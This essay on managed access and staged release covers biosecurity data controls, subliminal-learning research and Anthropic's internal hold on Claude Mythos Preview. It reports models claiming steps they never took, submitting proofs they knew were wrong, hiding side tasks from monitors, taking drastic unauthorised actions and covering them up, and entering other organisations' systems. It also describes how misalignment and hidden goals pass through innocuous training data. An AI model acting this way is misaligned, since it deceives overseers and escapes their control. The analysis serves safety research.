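The main drawback of these restrictions is that a reader who doubts the 97% figure can't check it without applying to IBBIS. A reader who gets the data and finds a mistake may also be unable to publish all the evidence, because of the promise not to disclose the data. The authors reply that approved researchers can repeat and extend the work, and that the arrangement allowed them to publish more. Alexanian said that protein designers had found even the preliminary version more convincing than earlier warnings, which often contained little data. A few years earlier, another team had used AI to design molecules predicted to act like nerve agents and did not openly publish the structures. Managed access is clearly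 better for checking results than not publishing them, though worse than open publication.

Another objection is that a private organisation decides who may see scientific evidence. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, and it does seem neutral between applicants, but it is less independent of the study. Alexanian co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft, whose scientists led the project, pays for the scheme. A critic who wants to show that the paper is wrong has to apply to an organisation with a stake in it, and if IBBIS refuses, the critic's reply goes back to IBBIS. None of this suggests that the committee has treated anyone unfairly, but a right of appeal to somebody unconnected with the paper would be a simple improvement.

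The committee may also misjudge who is legitimate. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. This mattered for bird flu, since some of the laboratories with the most urgent need for the 2012 papers were in poorer countries with outbreaks in poultry. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make each decision instead of an automated check.

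### Managed access to design software

Carter and Butchello wrote their proposal for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks. They sort AI models that produce biological designs and predictions into four risk levels, according to how much each model could help someone cause harm. The lowest level might include a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact, and the highest might include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments.

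Access also depends on whether users download the model or send requests to a copy that the developer runs.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use the developer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

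Where the table requires only an identified, legitimate user, a developer might confirm an email address or phone number and an affiliation. To establish a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or look at an identity document, and check that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, it would also look at funding documents or ask one of the applicant's colleagues. The rules for using the developer's copy are looser because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep its safeguards in place. Using that copy also helps scientists who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves.

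Even the strictest of these checks is lighter than what DNA sellers do for high-risk orders, which often includes asking for signed approval from a biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello go easier on low-risk models because software supplies designs and no physical material. That reasoning is fair for a single design, but someone who downloads the full model can make as many designs as they like, and little except a licence agreement may stop them from passing the model on.

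Grading risk is also a weak point, because there is no established method and many developers lack the biosecurity expertise to do it well. A developer who wants users will be tempted to choose the lower of two plausible risk levels.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that those committees took years to start rewarding researchers for releasing software openly, and that most still would not count a managed release as a real contribution. A laboratory would also have to pay to host its model for years. Microsoft's endowment solved that problem for one dataset, but most academic laboratories have no such donor. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap hosting and pay for shared platforms, which would help with the bills but do little for a young researcher's career. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear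 Threat Initiative has said the organization will next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### Graded controls on pathogen data

Developers can't easily train a model to predict how viruses behave without data about viruses, so *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting some of that data before any model learns from it. Its five levels range from the lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, to the highest, which covers data that could teach a model how viruses with pandemic potential become more dangerous than their natural forms. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for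 genetic engineering.

There is some evidence that this would work. The developers of two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes a close link between a model's training data and what it can do. If models learn to predict dangerous traits from ordinary genetic sequences, the levels will need revising. The controls would also apply only to new data, not to data that is already public.

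For the most sensitive data, the proposal comes close to a quarantine. Approved researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. A checker can read a table of results, but can't tell what a trained model has learned by reading its weights. Bloomfield and colleagues would not let the weights of models trained on high-hazard data leave at all.

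Restrictions like these might make some data easier to get. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly because American biological data sit in separate, incompatible collections. A hospital or company that now shares no data might share it with approved users.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing can save lives. This exception is easier to defend than Apollo's rule for a gravely ill astronaut, because the pathogen is already spreading, while Apollo's rule could have let a new infection out of quarantine. But researchers who copy the data will still have them when the outbreak ends, so lifting the restrictions is in practice permanent. Officials would need to define "significant" before an outbreak starts, when nobody is yet pressing them for the data.

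## Training data that looked clean and still carried a model's traits

*Subliminal Learning*, a July 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues, reports that a language model came to prefer owls after training only on lists of numbers. The numbers came from a copy of the same model that the researchers had told to love owls. An inspector could not tell by looking at such a dataset what a model would learn from it, but grading pathogen data by hazard assumes that an inspector can.

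### The owl experiment

The team was studying distillation, a common way to make a cheaper model by training it (the *student*) to imitate another (the *teacher*). The design is simple enough that others have repeated it, including van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but properly formatted numbers. The student starts as a copy of the teacher without the instruction, and the researchers fine-tune it (train it further) on the remaining replies. Finally, they ask the student many versions of a question about its favourite animal.

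Fine-tuning itself might change a model's favourite animal, so Cloud's team trained a control student on numbers from a copy of the model that had not been instructed to love owls. According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the student trained on the owl-loving teacher's numbers chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

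The team also used a misaligned teacher, one that gave harmful answers, and removed numbers with negative associations from its lists. The student still gave harmful answers, such as advising a user who complained about her husband to murder him in his sleep.

Inspecting the data did not reveal the trait. Cloud's team asked other AI models to look for it, and the models did not find it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell numbers written by a panda-preferring model from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although a student model trained on the first set did come to prefer pandas. The two sets must differ somehow, because nothing else distinguished that student from the one trained on ordinary numbers. The most sensitive test anyone used was to train a copy of the model on the data and question it, much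 as Apollo's staff exposed mice to Moon dust, but this works only if the tester knows which question to ask.

### How a number can carry a preference

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training that changes its preference among animals also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A made-up model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a student model can recover the preference from the numbers. The model's preference for owls is *a*, and the number it writes is 2*a* + *b*. Both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 1, so it now writes 2 instead of 0.

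The student also starts at zero and learns to write 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so it raises *a* twice as fast as *b*. The student first writes 2 when *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4. It has picked up most of the teacher's fondness for owls from training data that never mentioned them.

Suppose a third model is wired differently and writes *b* − 2*a*. Learning to write 2 lowers its *a* to −0.8, so the same data make it dislike owls. If a model's numbers don't depend on *a*, the data don't change how much it likes owls.

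Cloud's paper proves a general version of this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as follows. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The core of the argument is short for a teacher close to the shared start. Let *d* be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The student's step is then proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*, and its component along *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It fails to move closer only if the teacher's new trait leaves these outputs unchanged. A student with a different start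 has a different *J*, so the component along *d* is no longer a square and the step can move the student either towards the teacher or away from it.

The theorem covers one small training step near the shared start, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using the ten digit outputs. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then read 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% by chance.

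At about 78% of steps, the student's update pointed very slightly in the direction of reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of the update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three extra outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism causes the effect, at least in a tiny network.

### Unrelated models and other limits

Cloud told VentureBeat that using different base models for the teacher and the student "might be sufficient to prevent the phenomenon." His team had mainly seen the effect when both were the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar set. Different models represent the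 same animal differently, so a set that produces the preference in one model may not produce it in another.

Cloud's advice now looks less safe. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used the small Pythia models, which come in versions with different starting weights or training data order. They measured the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. By chance, this share would rarely have exceeded about 5%.

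| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

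Number lists can transfer a preference between unrelated models, but the effect is usually weak. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that its general language ability got worse.

The effect crossed between different models more easily when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities also cover animal names, and Tang and colleagues found that hiding the names sharply reduced the transfer.

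Even between copies of one model, the effect is inconsistent. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for its control, while Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw the effect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, so "artifact" seems too strong, though they used a much smaller model.

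Nief and colleagues' other finding matters more to an inspector, because a test that left out Qwen's one-line default system prompt would have passed a student that had clearly acquired a trait. The Qwen student was trained under that prompt on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves. When asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50% of answers. Without the prompt, it did so in 13%, close to the 9% before training.

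A trait can also pass beyond the first student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains in which each student's data trained the next, and reports that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later students.

### A hazard for some recipients only

A list of numbers generated by a misaligned model is harmless in a spreadsheet and nearly harmless as training data for most other models, but training a closely related model on it may be dangerous. Nobody could discover this danger by examining the numbers without knowing that related models can pick up traits from such data. A release criterion for the data therefore has to specify who will receive it and what they may do with it.

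This upsets the usual order of a staged release, in which the developer's own staff get the material first. An unreleased model's closest relatives are usually the developer's other models, so using the model's outputs internally may be riskier than giving them to a stranger. Anyone can obtain a relative of an open-weight model, and Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed Cloud's study for *Nature*, described to Live Science how an attacker could exploit that. The attacker trains a hidden goal into an open model and uses it to write data that others find useful. A model fine-tuned from the same base on those data may then pick up the goal.

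Traits can also pass through outputs other than text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model only scored answers that the student had written, but the student still acquired the judge's hidden trait. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment transferred when the teacher supplied only the probability of each word the student wrote, and that the transfer was stronger than when students trained on the teacher's own text. So limiting an untrusted model to very short answers may not protect a student that trains on thousands of them.

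These experiments provide no evidence about effects on human readers. The theorem requires a student with nearly the same weights as the teacher, trained to reproduce its outputs, which doesn't describe a person reading a report. A misaligned model might persuade someone with a bad argument, but that is a separate danger. Cloud's team also didn't show that a model can pass on a trait deliberately, since their teachers were only continuing lists of numbers. Most of the traits were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree, and Nature Asia notes that researchers still need to find out how more complex ones behave.

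### Could anyone sterilise data?

Sterilizing data the way heat sterilizes a Mars sample would mean destroying every hidden pattern while keeping the useful part. It's hard to see how any treatment could do this, because the pattern may lie in the same words or numbers that make the data useful.

These experiments are designed so that filtering by content fails. Even checking for correctness doesn't help much. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) kept only the worked maths solutions that reached the right answer. Students based on the Gemma model still became 13 percentage points more likely, on average, to name the teacher's animal. By the same reasoning, a machine-verified proof could pass on traits of the model that wrote it to a model trained on it.

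A finer filter works better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that most of the signal is in the few places where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Hiding those places from the student mostly removes the effect, but a developer who doesn't know the trait has no obvious way to find them.

Egan and colleagues tried to remove that requirement. They had one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on each, and compared the changes in the weights. The trait changed the weights in nearly the same way each time, while the changes from skills varied by task, so the most consistent change corresponded to the trait. Exaggerating that change made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait. The researchers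 could then subtract the change with almost no loss of skill.

This is a promising way to look for an unknown trait, but it always finds some consistent change, even in data from a harmless teacher. It can also miss a trait that appears in only some of the data. Egan and colleagues consider that failure largely benign, because a student would not reliably inherit such a trait. I'm less sure, because a habit of writing security holes into one kind of program would appear in only some of the data and still be very dangerous.

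Rewriting has had mixed results, partly because researchers have rewritten different things. In several models, shuffling a teacher's numbers nearly stopped the transfer, which suggests that their order carried the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each one. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models. A developer who declared shuffled data free of the trait after testing it on one model could therefore be wrong about another.

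A model that paraphrases text can add its own traits to it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) asked a dolphin-loving teacher model to paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as software updates and microscopes. Strict checks confirmed that the meaning had not changed. Student models trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. Paraphrasing by an untrusted model therefore can't be used to clean its own data or data from other sources. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that paraphrasing only the questions in a dataset, and not the teacher's answers, also often failed to clean it.

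They had more success treating the student. Their method penalises it early in training for drifting from its original behaviour, then gradually relaxes the penalty. Across five models that learned from worked maths solutions, the teacher's preference rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.3, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement in maths. Kitkana and Arora tried the same method on their digit reader, which still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without it. Whoever releases a dataset also can't make the recipients train this way.

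Independent re-creation comes closest to removing all of a model's traits from a dataset. A trusted person or model writes a new dataset for the same task without copying the old one, so none of the original wording remains to carry a pattern. This is often impractical, because people usually want an untrusted model's data when no trusted source can produce anything as good.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a compromise for developers who have datasets from several sources. The developer fine-tunes one model on each dataset, then has the models write new answers together, keeping only what they agree on. In the simplest version, each possible next word gets the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If one model gives "panda" a 30% chance and another gives it 2%, the word gets 2%, before a final adjustment that makes the probabilities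 add up to 100%. In tests with one source that carried a preference for pandas and another that carried a preference for eagles, the new student model kept a skill that both sources taught and mostly lost the preferences. The method assumes that more sources share the skill than share any one fault. If two suppliers both bought data generated by the same untrusted model, their datasets would share its faults as well.

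The remaining option is to release the data unchanged and restrict which models may train on them. This is practical inside one company if someone records which model wrote each dataset and which base model every student started from. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping these records and also testing the model that wrote the data, which may be easier than finding its traits in a list of numbers. Outside the company, the restriction depends on recipients knowing which models their own were derived from and keeping the data's origin labeled when they merge datasets. Tang and colleagues' results also mean that allowing only unrelated models to train on the data lowers the risk without removing it, so the restriction suits data from a teacher suspected of minor quirks better than data from one that may be seriously misaligned.

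## Claude Mythos Preview: a one-day hold and a staged release

Until February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as routine tests during training suggested that it was ready. They could use even an early version in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs on a real computer, sometimes without a person approving each step. A faulty model could therefore do damage inside the company before it reached anyone outside. Staff also use the company's models to generate training data, so a fault might pass to later models.

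With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour quarantine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results published on 7 April, describes the hold and what it missed.

### Twenty-four hours in February

Anthropic introduced the hold because the model's abilities had grown so much during training. A model this good at software could do more harm on the company's own network if it acted against the company's interests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines six ways such behavior might lead to lasting damage, including deliberately poor safety research, hidden weaknesses in code and poisoned training data for later models.

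For 24 hours, the company let only a small group of testers use the model and kept it out of its agentic tools, in which a model acts on a computer by itself. Meanwhile, staff working on alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks.

Several checks tested how the model chose to behave. Another AI model put it through simulated situations that offered chances to misbehave, and the team repeated this after suppressing the tested model's internal signals that it was being tested. Security specialists pressed it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. A second group of checks measured what the model could do if it tried, such as evade safeguards, reason without writing it down, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills. The team also reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training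 and gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding models.

The team combined the results into one recommendation. Research leadership reviewed it and lifted the block, and the first early version became available inside the company on 24 February.

### What the checks found and missed

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims of the model's own that conflict with its developers' aims, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal the weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It also claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, and sometimes submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

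The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. The model took drastic, unauthorised steps to finish tasks, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. The company admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. It then changed the training several times, and reports that the final version is much better but not entirely free of the problem.

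Anthropic still thinks the model had no hidden goal and was trying to do its assigned work by unacceptable means. If so, Anthropic reached the right conclusion about hidden goals during the hold but missed a separate hazard, recklessness. Apollo's planners ran a similar risk when they stopped looking for life in general in Moon rocks and tested only for harm to living things.

The company gives three reasons for the miss. The worst behaviour tended to occur in long tasks, and the AI model that ran the simulations had trouble convincingly faking sessions that long. The small test group met few of the situations that the whole company later created. Finally, the team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on blatant failures.

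Better tools could help with the long tasks, and a longer hold would leave time for subtle faults to appear. Anthropic also plans to rehearse its tests on an earlier version of the next model, so that the team doesn't spend the hold fixing the tests. The size of the test group is harder to change. Each additional tester exposes the model to new situations but also gives an unexamined model another route into the company's systems, and with enough testers the hold would become ordinary use.

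### How many completions it takes to see a rare fault

A *completion* is one response from a model, and a long task can involve hundreds. When Anthropic monitored early versions of Mythos Preview, it found clear dishonesty in fewer than 2 in a million completions.

If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of completions, the chance that *n* independent completions all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

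*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

With *p* at 0.000002, *n* is about 1.5 million. The reported rate is an upper bound, so *n* may need to be larger.

Suppose 50 testers each produced 1,000 completions during the one-day hold, for a total of 50,000. These numbers are invented. The table applies the same formula to three of the rates Anthropic reported for early versions, treating each interaction as independent.

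| Behaviour | Reported rate | Number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 50,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Getting around a restriction | Under 1 in 10,000 completions | At least 30,000 | At most 99% |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 2 in 1,000,000 completions | At least 1,500,000 | At most 10% |
| Clear cover-up in Claude Code | Under 1 in 1,000,000 transcripts | At least 3,000,000 | At most 5% |

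The 50 testers would need at least 30 days to reach 1.5 million completions. A one-day hold, like the 21-day lunar quarantine, can detect only problems that appear before it ends.

Reviewers also have to spot the behaviour among the false alarms. If the monitor caught only half the real instances, reviewers would need 3 million completions to have the same chance of finding one.

The 0.0002% is an average over all monitored work inside the company, and a behaviour may be much more common in some kinds of work. If all the dishonesty occurred in the 1% of completions from very long tasks, the rate in those tasks would be 1 in 5,000. A tester who knew this could use only long tasks and would need about 15,000 completions.

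Anthropic later disclosed, in 2026, four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises that a contractor had built and that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which puts the rate of such incidents at roughly 1 in 120 million transcripts. But when Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

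At that rate, two runs would have given a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour. It had looked extremely rare because the situation that triggered it was rare, and Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Testers gain far more by thinking of the right situation than by collecting more completions from the usual ones. A simulation may exaggerate or understate what a model would do on a real network, but the gap between two runs and hundreds of millions of transcripts is too large for that to change the conclusion.

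### Why monitoring has to count as part of the test

Nobody can anticipate every situation, so part of the search for faults has to happen in real work. If 3,000 employees each produced 500 completions a day, their company would generate 1.5 million daily. If faults appear only at that scale, the hold is a first screening, and most of the testing happens during the weeks of monitored use that follow.

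Real work also gives a model less reason to suspect a test, so its behaviour there is better evidence of what it will do later. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested.

However, monitored use is a poor test unless the developer decides in advance which findings would stop it. Much of the monitoring also consisted of searching records of completed work. That is acceptable if the damage is a deleted file with a backup, but it can't prevent a leak, because the information is already out by the time anyone sees the record.

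The monitor can also miss things. Anthropic checked whether newer monitors would have caught the security-exercise incidents, and found that one that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The company's first search overlooked the transcripts containing a January 2026 incident, which did not come to light until August at the earliest.

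Retraining a model also weakens the evidence collected so far. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version of Mythos Preview. To support the claim that the rate of cover-ups is below 1 in a million, staff would need about 3 million transcripts from that version. Transcripts from earlier versions can help identify likely faults, but they can't show that the new training removed them.

Three weeks after Anthropic published its account, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argued that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control. It calls for staged deployment, live monitoring, procedures for handling incidents, and "recurrent authorization", meaning that permission to use the model has to be renewed. The numbers support this argument, since a decision based on 50,000 completions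 should be reviewed after 1.5 million.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili also criticise the way Anthropic explained the model's risk. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that a climber can stay at home, while the public is more like passengers on an aircraft that AI keeps in the air. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's main point, that a better-aligned model can still pose more risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one but does ten times as many tasks, it will cause five times as many incidents.

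### From the company to the public

On 7 April Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided $100 million worth of use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The early access would give partners time to repair their programs before a model this capable became widely available.

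Anthropic kept the model from the public mainly because outsiders could use its hacking skills. The incidents inside the company had little to do with the decision. The 24-hour hold had tested for a different risk, that the model itself would misbehave, and a model could pass either test and fail the other. Anthropic says its formal safety policy did not require the restriction, so the company could have lifted it at any time.

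Each wider stage of release brings more varied use, but the developer sees less of it. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that the company can monitor its models far less well at other organisations than among its own staff. Early outside users of Mythos Preview had reported no serious alignment incidents, but this is weaker evidence than the same result from inside Anthropic because it depends on customers noticing and reporting problems. The company had also urged these users not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse.

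Anthropic made the general release on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. In April it had said it hoped to offer this level of ability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and in June it judged that they could. Separate AI systems detect requests about subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic chose to block some harmless requests to release the model sooner, and plans to narrow the filters over time. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters removed.

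Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. This restores some of the visibility the company loses when it releases a model outside the company, but it reduces its customers' privacy.

However, Fable 5 was a new model, and the stages between February and June had tested its predecessor, Mythos Preview. In internal trials, Fable 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview and did slightly worse on most measures of alignment. Anthropic learned from the earlier stages what to look for, but those stages could not rule out new faults in Fable 5.

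Anthropic could still withdraw the model, because customers never receive the weights and only use copies that the company controls. It suspended access to both new models soon after the launch and later restored it. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* dates the suspension to 12 June and attributes it to a US export-control directive.

Some models never leave the first stage. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company intends it for internal use only. Partners and the public won't be able to report problems with such a model, so the company has to find them all through its own monitoring.

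### How OpenAI staged GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse and let some outside researchers study the larger versions. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

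OpenAI gave everyone a small model and then larger ones, while Anthropic gave a powerful model to a few people and then a similar one to many. OpenAI's approach is fairer, since nobody has to apply, and it lets outsiders examine each version freely. But a small model may lack the dangerous ability, in which case months of harmless use are weak evidence about the large one. Anthropic's early users had a model with the dangerous ability from the start, so their experience was more relevant to the decision about wider release.

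OpenAI also released the weights each time, so it could delay the next version but could not withdraw the last one. It had no traffic to monitor, so it had to look for misuse in the outside world, where machine-written spam is hard to trace to a particular model. Its control over the timing was also limited. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

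GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and critics have often called OpenAI's caution excessive. But OpenAI could not have been sure of this in February 2019, and taking nine months to find out was reasonable. A stronger criticism is that OpenAI never said exactly what evidence would have led it to withhold the full model.

A hold before internal use makes sense only for models that can take actions. GPT-2 could only write text, so OpenAI had no reason to worry about what it might do on the company's own computers.

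### Whether Anthropic repeated the hold

In April Anthropic concluded that the hold had been worthwhile, despite what it missed, and promised to repeat it for future models. The April system card has a section on the hold. The contents lists of four later cards, from May to September, include no such section, though Anthropic may have continued the hold without giving it one.

Whether Anthropic kept its promise matters less for two of the four models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each describes a model that was no more capable overall than one the company already had. The promise mattered most for Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, each of which was the most capable model Anthropic had released at the time. A sentence in each card giving the dates and result of the hold would let outsiders see whether the company had kept its promise.

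The cards show that monitoring of internal use continued. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both worked around safety measures in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic has also added monitors that can block an action while it is happening, and tests based on the security-exercise incidents. The tests should catch the same fault if it returns but are less likely to catch an unfamiliar one, and Anthropic expects that gaps remain.

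In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, which Anthropic's pre-release testing had not predicted.

### The developer as judge

Anthropic's employees ran the checks during the hold, wrote the recommendation and lifted the block. Their colleagues were waiting to use the model, and the company hoped to earn money from it. Outsiders could first read about the hold on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

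Anthropic's description of the hold also contains no release criterion. The team learned that the model was better at hiding side tasks and sometimes knowingly submitted false proofs, but still recommended going ahead. That may well have been reasonable, but outsiders can't tell which result would have led the team to refuse, and the team may not have decided that in advance.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's initial assessments of its own models can be too lenient. In July it described the first three security-exercise incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said.

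Anthropic can reply that it published this correction itself, as it did the failures of the hold. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested Mythos Preview before the April release, and Anthropic planned to show some external reviewers the passages it had removed from the public risk update. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic published critical reviews by an internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and largely agreed with both. METR is now investigating the security-exercise incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

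These checks are substantive and go beyond what the law required in February. But an outside review done afterward can't stop a model from entering the company's tools, and a review within 24 hours might be too shallow to be very useful. When METR assessed whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, it wrote that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

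A developer has a selfish reason to be careful at this stage, since its own computers are at risk. That reason is weaker for harms that fall on other people, such as a leak of their data or a fault passed on to a future public model. An outside body could help without lengthening the hold. It could agree with the developer beforehand on which results would block internal use, let the developer make the decision on the day, and then check the records to see whether the developer had followed the agreement.

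## Machine-found proofs and code-breaking results

Anthropic itself assessed Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it, and outsiders have to take much of that assessment on trust. A mathematical proof requires far less trust, because anyone can run a small program that checks every step. The result is the same whether a famous professor or an untrusted model wrote the proof.

### How a program checks a proof

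Somebody first has to write the proof in a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning. Many mathematicians use Lean, a language with its own checking program. The part of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid, called the *kernel*, is only a few thousand lines of code and contains a short list of rules for deriving one statement from others.

Suppose a model outputs the claim that two odd numbers, *a* and *b*, always add up to an even number. In the proof below, *k* and *m* are whole numbers.

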